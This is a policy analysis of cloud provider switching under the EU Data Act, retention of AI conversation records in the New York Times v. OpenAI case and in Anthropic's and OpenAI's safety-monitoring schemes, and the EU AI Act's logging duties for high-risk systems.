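Suppose a company keeps 500 terabytes of scanned documents with Amazon and wants to move to a competitor. Large cloud providers usually let customers upload data for free but charge a transfer fee, or egress fee, for each gigabyte that leaves. Amazon's American list prices long ranged from about 9 cents a gigabyte for small volumes down to 5 cents for very large ones. At those rates, the company would pay between $25,000 and $45,000 to move its documents. Copying them over a ten-gigabit-per-second line would take less than five days.

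The company's software may be much harder to move. If its programs look up customers in DynamoDB, Amazon's proprietary database service, its engineers have to choose another database, convert the records and rewrite the queries. They may also have to rebuild the rules on who can see what, the alarms that warn of faults and the automatic tasks that start when a new document arrives. Every proprietary service that saved the company work when it was adopted adds to the work of switching providers.

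File storage is a partial exception. Amazon opened its Simple Storage Service, or S3, in 2006. A program stores a file by sending a web request that names the file and the "bucket" to hold it, and similar requests fetch, list and delete files. Developers wrote so much software around these requests that other storage companies copied them. Customers who move to one of those companies can often keep their programs and change only the access credentials and the address the programs contact. S3's interface became a de facto standard without any law or standards body behind it. AI companies later copied one another's model interfaces in much the same way.

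Competitors' copies of Amazon's S3 interface usually handle basic storing and fetching, but they may lack its permission rules or newest features. Amazon can also change the interface without consulting anyone. Microsoft's own storage service uses a different interface, so programs written for S3 need changes or a translation layer to work there. Sharing an interface also doesn't reduce the transfer fee.

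### What the EU Data Act requires

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers on no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The contract must set out these rights in writing, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. Providers must also remove commercial, technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to leaving, as the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper explains in *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*.

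Until 12 January 2027, switching charges, including transfer fees, may not exceed the provider's direct costs. After that date, the provider may charge nothing. A-Team Insight, a trade publisher, dates the cost limit from January 2024, while the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) dates it from September 2025. The Act's text gives the earlier date, when the law entered into force, but its duties did not apply until the later one.

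Customers can still face other costs. A company that uses two providers side by side may have to pay for data that moves between them, though only at cost. Leaving a provider could also remain expensive without a transfer fee. A-Team Insight notes that providers may charge clearly disclosed penalties for ending a contract early. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the Act has no detailed rules on how the right to switch affects customers who accepted a two- or three-year term in return for a discount.

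The Act's strictest requirements apply to providers of basic computing, meaning servers, networks and the virtual machines that run on them. They must take "all reasonable measures in their power" to help the customer reach functional equivalence with the new provider, according to the article text that Hannes Snellman reproduces. This means that, for features both services share, the same input produces a materially comparable result. The old provider does not have to rebuild the service on its competitor's systems. According to Faegre Drinker, it must provide information, documentation, technical support and, where appropriate, tools.

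Providers of databases, development platforms and finished software have a lighter duty. They must offer open interfaces free of charge to customers and to the new provider, and export the customer's data in a common machine-readable format. If the EU lists a common standard for a type of service, providers have a year to become compatible with it. They do not have to ensure that the new service behaves like the old one.

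Legislators had a sensible reason for this difference. A rented server with an ordinary operating system runs a program in much the same way whichever provider runs it, so equivalence is a realistic target. Two databases may store and search data so differently that equivalence would require one company to copy the other's product. But as a result, the strictest technical duty applies where switching was already easiest. cloudmagazin (2026), a magazine about cloud computing, says the Act lowers legal and financial barriers but does not remove technical dependence.

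Unlike CALEA, which spared old telephone switches, the Data Act's switching rules also cover contracts that customers had signed before it applied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening this in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. For contracts signed by 12 September 2025, the proposal would free small and mid-sized providers from most switching duties, along with providers that had largely adapted a service to one customer's needs. Basic computing would stay fully covered, and the limits on switching charges would remain for everyone. The proposal doesn't change any contracts until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and in July 2026 cloudmagazin still reported that switching charges would end in January 2027.

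The proposed exemption would be a form of grandfathering, and there is a fair argument for it in the case of custom-built services. Without it, a provider that priced such a contract before the law existed may have to renegotiate it and document a system that only one customer uses. The exemption would also apply to fewer contracts as the old ones expired, although customers and providers might extend them to keep their terms.

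### Changes that one company can make alone

Microsoft could provide its logs for free without anyone else's agreement. It had to change what each licence included, add storage and introduce the change gradually, all within systems it controlled. Cloud providers could likewise drop exit fees on their own. Taylor Wessing reports that the coming ban led some providers to drop them early. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all did so for departing customers in early 2024, almost three years before the deadline.

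A common interface is of little use until several companies support it. If only one provider redesigns its database to match a proposed standard, it has paid for the redesign, but its customers still have no compatible provider to switch to. Arthur's example involves the same problem, since the better technique offers its first adopters too little. This wasn't a problem for S3 because Amazon's interface was already popular when competitors copied it, so each competitor's service immediately worked with existing software.

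Part of the logging problem was also outside any single company's control. Microsoft could supply records from its own cloud, but implementation of M-21-31 stalled because agencies had to collect logs from thousands of other devices and programs, store them together and hire people to read them.

Changes that make it easier to switch providers can help even with old data. A new export tool can move files that a customer stored ten years ago, because the files still exist. Changes to logging only help from the time they are made, since no later rule could create the log entries that Microsoft had never collected for Commerce.

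### Whether common interfaces slow improvement

Cloud providers argue that uniform interfaces would hold back better services. Once a standard fixes what a database can do, a company with a new idea has to persuade a committee that includes its competitors, or leave the idea out. Customers chose many proprietary services because the services did something new. The dispute over the telephone industry's wiretap standard shows that having to agree on a standard can cause delays.

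The usual reply is that a standard can set a minimum and let companies add to it. S3's history supports this. In December 2020 Amazon began guaranteeing that a program reading an S3 file immediately after an update gets the new version. The requests stayed the same, so existing software gained the improvement without changes. Meanwhile, competitors sold storage through the same interface and competed on price.

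S3 is an easy case, though, because storing and fetching files takes only a few simple requests. With a database, the query language and the way records are organised are much of what the customer is buying, so a shared minimum standard would either cover too little to make switching easy or force providers to redesign their products. Features that a provider adds to a standard also make switching hard again, because customers who build on them cannot take them to another provider.

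The providers' argument is therefore strong for complex services and weak for file storage. It does not justify transfer fees for any service, because charging customers to move their data out does not improve an interface. The Data Act largely follows this division. It bans switching charges for every type of service but does not require providers to develop new technologies or hand over trade secrets to help a customer leave. A company that rents plain servers can expect considerable help with a move. One that has built its business on a provider's own database will get its records back in a readable file but is responsible for rewriting its software.

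## Keeping and deleting records of AI conversations

The log that exposed the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service recorded access to mailboxes but not the contents of the emails. An AI provider's log can contain the whole conversation, including what a user typed about an illness, a divorce or an unreleased product. This makes it better evidence than most security logs but also a greater threat to privacy. Providers chose how long to keep their logs, largely to reassure users and win business customers, and those choices determined what courts and investigators could later obtain.

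### The usual arrangements

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer described how long the company kept conversations in each of its products (Lightcap, 2025, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*). The last column of the table shows which products were covered by a court order that OpenAI was then fighting.

| Product | OpenAI's ordinary practice | Covered by the order? |
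|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Kept until the user deletes the chat, then erased within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides; deleted or unsaved chats erased within 30 days | Yes |
| API, standard terms | Erased from OpenAI's logs after 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set the period; deleted chats erased within 30 days | No |
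| API with zero data retention | Never logged | No |

OpenAI stores chats partly so that consumers can return to them. A business that uses the API can save whatever it needs in its own application, so it gains little from a second copy on OpenAI's servers. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible examples so that staff can review them.

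OpenAI (2025) argued to a New York court that it deletes data because people speak more freely when they control which conversations it keeps. They use ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows and questions about a relative's illness. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to delete data, since it advertises zero data retention to businesses alongside encryption and contracts for handling American health records.

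Those businesses then make promises of their own. Companies that sell legal research tools built on OpenAI's models, for example, rely on OpenAI's retention policy when dealing with their own clients. Thousands of contracts may therefore depend on a provider's retention period staying the same.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. They alleged that it had trained its models on their articles, and that people were using ChatGPT to read those articles without paying. The second allegation made users' conversations possible evidence.

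OpenAI told the Times's lawyers about its deletion practices in February 2024, and wrote that keeping every conversation indefinitely would be burdensome and "not feasible". By OpenAI's account, the newspapers did not ask it to stop deleting conversations until ten months later. According to the *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025), the magistrate judge refused a request for wholesale preservation in January 2025 but asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. The judge wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI answered that it was reluctant to preserve everything, and the reasons it cited, its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, were matters of policy and law rather than technical obstacles.

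The newspapers tried again in May. A day after their letter reached the court, Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting output logs and to store separately the logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI objected on 3 June that the newspapers had no evidence that deleted chats mattered. It already held tens of billions of consumer conversations and had offered a sample. The newspapers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete the chat. OpenAI called this speculation and said the newspapers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims.

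That percentage supports both sides' arguments. It means the order preserved the private conversations of an enormous number of people unconnected to the lawsuit. But the remaining 0.006% of ten billion conversations would be 600,000, and nobody could identify those before deletion without examining all ten billion.

The newspapers were also right that a sample of surviving chats is representative only if deletion is unrelated to content. Suppose users delete a tenth of all chats, and the deleted ones contain copied articles five times as often as the rest. The rate across all chats is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 5) = 1.4 times the rate among the surviving chats, so a sample of the latter would understate it by 29%. To find out whether deleted chats differ, someone has to keep some of them. The court asked for a way to compare deleted and surviving chats, OpenAI proposed one, and the court endorsed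 it on 27 May. Such a comparison needs only a limited batch of deleted chats, so it does not justify keeping every chat indefinitely.

OpenAI's objection was strongest for the API. API customers could not choose which logs to delete, because OpenAI erased all of them after 30 days. The theory that guilty users delete logs to hide what they did therefore did not apply, but the court still kept the API under the order.

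#### What turned out to be feasible

OpenAI had called indefinite retention "not feasible" in 2024. But within two weeks of the order, it was keeping the text of prompts and answers from both consumer ChatGPT and the API, using steps that were "immediately available". OpenAI said that complying with the order's full wording would have taken months of engineering and significant changes to its data systems. The public version of its filing omits the exact time and cost.

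The court accepted this limit and confined the order to what OpenAI had already done, so the existing system again helped determine how much the law required. "Not feasible" also appears to have covered several different obstacles. Saving text was quick, saving the rest would have been slow and expensive, and keeping chats that people had asked OpenAI to delete raised a legal conflict that only a court could resolve.

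#### What the order could not reach

Lightcap told customers with zero data retention that the order did not affect them, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or the answers. OpenAI did store ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, but the court clarified at the May hearing that the company need not preserve them. A judge could have reversed that decision the next day and saved any Enterprise conversations still on the servers, but no order could have recovered earlier conversations held under zero data retention.

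Because OpenAI ordinarily waited 30 days before erasing deleted chats, the order also preserved some chats that users had deleted before it was issued. The order came on 13 May 2025, but OpenAI later described the preserved data as dating from April to September. The delay probably explains the April start, since a chat deleted on 20 April could still have been on OpenAI's servers when the order came. A chat deleted in March would normally have been gone.

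In *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn that federal agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their interactions with AI.

#### How the duty ended

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve records as of 26 September 2025, 136 days after the order. Their agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The parties didn't explain the exception, but the likely reason is European rights to erasure.

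OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains the newspapers had named, wherever the requests came from. Most of the domains appear from their names to be news sites. This was far narrower than keeping everyone's chats, but it worked only because the newspapers by then had particular accounts in mind and OpenAI could match accounts to domains.

### Harm on day 0, a request on day 45

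A sample of conversations can be enough for the newspapers in a copyright case, because they want to know how often something happens. But someone investigating a particular harm needs a specific conversation, which a sample may not include.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers on day 0, after 20 days of preparation in separate conversations. The hospital takes some weeks to understand what happened, and on day 45 investigators ask the provider to preserve its records. The table uses 183 days for six months, the minimum time that the EU's AI Act requires certain logs of high-risk systems to be kept.

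| Provider's retention period | Conversations that survive on day 45 | Last day to save the attack itself | Last day to save the whole preparation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero data retention | None | – | – |
| 30 days | Day 15 onwards | Day 30 | Day 10 |
| Six months | Day −138 onwards | Day 183 | Day 163 |

With zero retention, investigators would find an empty log even if they called on day 1. They could still look for the provider's account and payment details, the hospital's security logs, and any records kept by the business whose account the attacker used.

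With a 30-day log, investigators arrive 15 days too late to save records of the attack and 35 days too late to save those from the start of the preparation. If the attacker kept using the account, they can still save the later conversations, which may be useful. A delay of this length is quite plausible. In the Microsoft intrusion, 32 days passed between the earliest activity Microsoft dated and the State Department's first alert.

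With consumer chats, the user decides whether to delete a conversation. If an attacker deletes one, the provider erases it within 30 days, but investigators can still find a careless user's undeleted conversation years later. The provider's records are therefore most complete for people who saw no reason to hide anything.

A longer retention period puts more people's privacy at risk. When traffic is steady, a thief who copies a six-month archive, or a litigant who obtains access to it, gets about six times as many conversations as they would from a 30-day archive. Almost all of those conversations will concern people who have harmed nobody. A fixed period also applies equally to a request for a recipe and a request for help with an attack, because the provider cannot always tell at the time which records will matter.

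### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic lengthened its data retention, though no court or legislature required it to. It released Claude Fable 5 and a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, on terms that required it to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The terms overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, and covered customers who used the models through other companies' cloud services.

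Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and discarding it at once would miss the pattern. Thieves had also used business customers' stolen credentials, which is hard to notice without comparing an account's traffic over time. Anthropic said it did not want the data for training.

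The rule applied only to models Anthropic classes as especially capable. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that customers eligible for zero retention can keep using older models under their existing agreements. This was a private form of grandfathering. The rule should still have spread faster than the American rule for telephone switches, since many customers want the newest model as soon as it is released.

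Customers reacted badly to the rule. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an adviser to businesses who described "an almost allergic reaction" and said the industry had totally rejected the rule. Some companies looked to open-weight models they could run themselves. Anthropic had written in an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that the rule posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but that it considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

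### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, and on 19 August 2026 it promised eligible API customers that it would continue to offer zero retention for its most advanced models (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). But it accepted much of Anthropic's account of the problem. Aleah Houze, an OpenAI policy manager, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question might come from an honest engineer, but together they may point to an attack.

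OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, separates the storage of conversations from the ability to read them:

1. The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems compare related conversations and look for signs of misuse.
3. If they find any, OpenAI receives a signal giving the category of the problem and its severity, without the text.
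4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it, and may choose to share the conversation with OpenAI, for example to appeal against a penalty.

OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider release in September, with a technical white paper. Consumer plans were not included.

"Zero data retention" therefore now means something narrower. In 2025 Lightcap could tell customers that OpenAI had nothing to preserve. Under Private Safety Processing, a record of the conversation exists for some time, but OpenAI's staff cannot read it.

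### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Customers can store the monitored conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and sends any warning directly to the customer, whose staff review it. The Stack reported that customers would hold the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storage and may add transfer fees.

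Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors for internal business purposes with zero retention, although it had called retention essential only weeks earlier. Its real-time checks continued to run on all traffic, but for those customers it temporarily stopped comparing traffic over time, which had been the reason for the rule.

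The engineering was easy enough that Anthropic could impose the retention rule on the day it released the models, but other companies' commitments made the rule hard to sustain. Customers told Anthropic that adding another company to the list of those trusted with their data meant notifying all their own clients and updating contracts. Many banks and law firms also face strict rules about who may see certain files. If a legislature required every provider to retain records for 30 days, providers would no longer fear losing customers to a laxer competitor, but customers would still have their own legal duties.

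| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | What reaches the provider's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic | Automated review by default, with staff access recorded |
| Zero data retention as OpenAI offered it in 2025 | Nobody at the provider | No stored text |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | Category and severity of an alert |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | No human review required |

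Both new systems move the evidence in the hospital case from the provider to the customer. If the attacker stole a bank's credentials, the bank has good reason to help, and it will still have the record on day 45 if its own policy keeps records that long. If the customer is the attacker, it may delete the record or refuse to hand over the keys. Investigators could at least learn from an OpenAI alert which customer to approach. Officials may also have to send a separate request to every business involved, when they once could have sent one to the provider.

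### The Attorney General's memorandum

The customers' own record-keeping became more important on 3 December 2026, when US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum to federal prosecutors. The Department of Justice (2026) announced it as guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the guidance covers many ordinary business tools.

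Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that they are now told to ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings and of what the AI system did. Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, without any employee's involvement.

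Blanche named zero data retention as one choice to examine. Prosecutors should ask whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. Other suggested questions are whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*) and requires no particular method of keeping records. Blanche also said the department has no role as a general regulator of AI. A company can therefore still lawfully choose zero retention, but it now faces the possibility of having to defend that choice to a prosecutor.

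A law firm should be able to use zero retention when summarising confidential documents, particularly if its own files show who requested each summary and how they used it. A manufacturer whose agent signs contracts would have more difficulty if neither it nor the provider had kept any record of the agent's instructions. The guidance favours keeping evidence somewhere but does not require the AI provider to hold it, which fits the new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic quite well.

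The guidance is a weak substitute for a logging law. It influences companies that worry about prosecution and want credit for good behaviour, so it will do little about a customer that sets out to commit fraud. It doesn't directly help a patient or a competitor who needs evidence for a private lawsuit. Prosecutors may also differ over what was reasonable, and Robinson notes that it is not yet clear how they will treat companies that delete records to comply with privacy laws. The task force behind the guidance can revise it at any time. But the guidance cost almost nothing to introduce, took effect without waiting for a technical standard, and lets companies adapt their records to the risk.

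### Keeping less than everything

The choice between storing every conversation and storing none is a false one, and several arrangements fall in between. They fail in different ways.

**Flagged exchanges only.** A provider could run each exchange through an automatic filter and save only the suspicious ones. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The provider would save 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, and would protect privacy very well by discarding about 99.9% of all exchanges.

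A filter finds only what its designers thought to look for. Developers building one to detect cyberattacks would have had no reason to flag a reproduced newspaper article or bad advice about an insurance claim. For a harm that nobody anticipated, the chance of finding the record might be close to the 0.1% for harmless exchanges. Filters that examine one exchange at a time also miss attacks split across several exchanges, which worry both companies. Storing everything for a short period helps with that problem. Anthropic's standard terms combine the two approaches by erasing conversations after 30 days unless they are part of a safety investigation.

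The provider could delete the text but keep metadata: the time of each request, the account, the exact model version, the length of the answer and any outside tools used. On day 45 the hospital's investigators would learn which account was active during the attack, and could then ask its owner for the text. For an agent, a record that it made a payment or deleted a file may be more useful than pages of conversation.

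Metadata does not include the model's answers, so it would settle few disputes about whether those answers were harmful or misleading. Keeping it also creates a privacy risk. The Salt Typhoon hackers stole records of who had telephoned whom, and a list of when someone consulted a medical or legal chatbot could be just as revealing.

A provider could add to its metadata a cryptographic hash of each exchange, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who later produced the full text could recalculate the code, and a match would show that nobody had altered it. This would suit systems in which the customer holds the text, because investigators would not have to rely on the customer's word that it was unchanged. The customer could still delete the text, and someone could identify a very short message by guessing likely wordings and comparing codes.

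**Removing personal details.** Wang raised the idea of anonymisation in January 2025. Software can find many names and addresses, and OpenAI (2025) describes a filter trained to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. Redacted chats could be enough for the newspapers, who need to see whether an answer copied an article, but would be much less useful to the hospital, whose investigators need to know who was typing. Removing names may also fail to protect the user, since a detailed account of a family dispute can identify the people in it.

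OpenAI kept the chats covered by the 2025 order in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. A law could require the same arrangement for ordinary records, with access only under a court order. This preserves the most evidence, but unlike deletion, it requires users to trust that the company will guard the archive and that later governments will not widen access to it.

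A combination of methods would probably work better than any one alone. A provider might keep full conversations in sealed storage for 30 days, metadata and hashes for six months, and flagged exchanges until an inquiry ends. In the hospital case, investigators on day 45 would have the account, the times and the model version. They would also have the text if the filter had flagged the attack or the customer had kept a copy. Otherwise, they would know that the attacker had used the model on day 0, but not what was in the model's replies.

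## The EU's logging duty for high-risk AI

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own retention periods for conversations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will set a minimum retention period for the logs of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as judging whether someone can repay a loan or recognising faces at a distance. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot usually belongs to neither group.

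### What the Act requires

Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people to:

- notice when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when someone has substantially modified it;
- monitor how it performs after it goes on the market, which is the job of the provider that developed it;
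- monitor its day-to-day operation, which is the job of the deployer that uses it.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show the start and end of each use, the database searched, the image or other input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the Act sets no minimum content for the logs of loan systems and all other high-risk uses. Authorities will be able to demand these logs, but the provider largely decides what they contain.

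Article 12 concerns what a system can record. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but it describes the system's general design, and only the logs record what happened in a particular case.

Control of the logs matters because several companies may handle one decision. A software firm might sell a bank a loan system that sends each application to another company's model. The software firm and the bank must keep their own logs, but neither controls the model company's logs. The model company may have no text to keep under zero data retention. Mahale notes that no single company has to hold the whole record.

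The Act sets out what logs must achieve and leaves their format to technical standards, much as CALEA did for wiretaps. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. Mahale looked for the missing detail in the European Commission's request for a logging standard, but found only an instruction to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12", which is the logging duty itself.

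The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows the same outline. It has separate headings for events related to hazards, substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by deployers, and it covers the four biometric records. According to its introduction, it sets requirements for deciding which events to log, and one heading is "continual reassessment of events to log". Providers will therefore probably have to work out much of the list themselves and revise it as their systems change.

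### Three missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards for the AI Act. The Commission first asked for them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It wanted them by April 2025, according to a timeline the organisations gave to the Council of the EU. The request referred to the proposed law, so in June 2025 the Commission replaced it with one based on the final text and set a new deadline of August 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported that the organisations had also missed a target of August 2025.

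In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, which they announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first finished standard appeared in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision to list it appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and checks its own work, so following it does not show that a company's logs are adequate.

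Two logging standards are still unfinished. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities and a way of organising the information in AI logs. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and adds the parts specific to Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that the international standard had reached its final draft in the spring, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it at that stage. The European draft was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, so it could not have been finished by the August deadline.

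iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition of the international standard. The Commission took about eleven weeks to list the quality management standard after CEN and CENELEC announced it. If it took as long again, providers would have about three months between the listing and the start of the logging duty in December 2027. The planned date is from an earlier stage of the work and may have changed.

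### Moving the start date

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble lists the lack of standards and guidance and the late creation of national authorities among the reasons. It also says that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs, but gives no figures.

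Sources differ on when the EU adopted this change. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, dates it to June 2026, when the Parliament approved the text on the 16th and the Council on the 29th. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, the date in its official title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the logging duty would have begun.

The postponement left in force some provisions that depend on logs. Mahale points out that since 2 August 2026, Article 86 has let people ask a deployer to explain the role of an Annex III system in a decision that affects them. Another article already requires providers to investigate the causes of serious incidents. For sixteen months, then, the Act provides for explanations and investigations without requiring anyone to keep the logs that could support them.

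The amending regulation lets the Commission's AI Office order a company under its supervision to retain the data and documents needed to check compliance. The office mainly supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms. But like the New York order against OpenAI, such an order can preserve only what a company's systems record.

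### Systems already on the market

Article 111, as amended, exempts systems on the market before the new start dates until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The Act's prohibitions still apply to them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

The AI Act's grandfathering is more generous than CALEA's, which protected equipment that carriers had already installed. The Act exempts a whole "type and model", so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the start date can go on selling identical units afterwards. A loan system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could be sold unchanged to new banks in 2030 without any duty to keep logs.

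The earlier replacement formula assumed that every new unit would comply. If a constant share *g* of new units belongs to exempt types, the compliant share after *t* years is instead

(1 − *g*)(1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*).

If a third of units are replaced each year and 40% of new units are exempt, 52% of all units comply after five years, compared with 87% if no new units were exempt. Compliance can never exceed 60% while the exempt share of new units, *g*, stays at 40%. In practice *g* should fall as companies redesign their products, though the exemption gives them a reason to delay redesigns.

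A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the check a provider makes before selling a system covered by the Act. An exempt system has usually not had one, so there is no list of expected changes to compare a new change against.

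Suppose the model company retires the model that the loan system uses, and the software firm has to switch to a newer one. The new model may treat some applicants differently, which is a good argument for calling the switch significant. If the switch is significant, exemptions for systems that depend on another company's API may not last long, because model companies often replace their models. If it counts as routine maintenance, the exemption could last through several generations of models.

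Article 111 may also weaken the right to an explanation in Article 86. Read literally, it exempts companies with older systems from the whole Act apart from the prohibitions, and until December 2027 every Annex III system on the market counts as an older system. A court could read the exemption more narrowly, because the literal reading would leave Article 86 with almost no effect for its first sixteen months.

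### What companies use in the meantime

Engineers created most existing AI log formats to find faults and control costs. The closest to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines shared names for the records software keeps of its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models. A "span" is the record of one operation, such as a single request. The conventions name each field and specify whether software must record it, should record it, or should omit it unless asked.

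OpenTelemetry recommends that software record the prompt, the answer and the developer's instructions to the model only if someone turns recording on, because this text can be sensitive and large. For working systems, it suggests storing the text separately under tighter access controls and putting only a reference in the log. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed tools to capture prompts by default as long as users could turn this off.

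OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still in development. According to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them as of 21 August. But changes to the conventions already have to accommodate existing users. OpenTelemetry tells makers of tools that use version 1.36.0 or earlier not to change the version their tools produce by default, so customers have to opt in to newer fields.

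Other formats compete with OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. According to a post on Vercel's forum, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, the company's widely used toolkit for building AI applications stored a model's answer under its own field name, and outside monitoring tools needed an adapter to read it. The security organisation OWASP has also published requirements for logging what AI agents do. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes one requirement that calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

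### A sample log entry

Suppose the loan system asks a model for a recommendation, and the model uses a tool to look up the applicant's credit history. The table combines the records of the model call and the tool call under OpenTelemetry's conventions. The last column gives the Article 12 purpose that each field would mainly serve. These matches are interpretations, because the Act doesn't list any of these fields for loan systems.

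| Field | Sample value | OpenTelemetry's rule | Main purpose under Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end time | 10:14:03–10:14:09 | Part of every span | All three |
| Type of operation | Chat | Required | Monitoring after sale |
| Model provider | Example AI | Required | Detecting modifications |
| Model requested | example-4 | Required if available | Detecting modifications |
| Model that answered | example-4-0228 | Recommended | Detecting modifications |
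| Conversation number | conv_5821 | Required if available | Monitoring by the deployer |
| Error type | None | Required after an error | Detecting risks |
| Randomness setting | 0.2 | Recommended | Detecting modifications |
| Amount of text in and out | 3,150 and 240 tokens | Recommended | Monitoring after sale |
| Tool used | Credit history lookup | Recommended | Monitoring by the deployer |
| Data sent to the tool, and its reply | – | Off by default | Detecting risks |
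| Instructions, application and answer | – | Off by default | Detecting risks; monitoring by the deployer |
| Loan application number | – | No field | Monitoring by the deployer |
| Employee who reviewed the answer | – | No field | Monitoring by the deployer |
| Bank's final decision | – | No field | Detecting risks; monitoring after sale |

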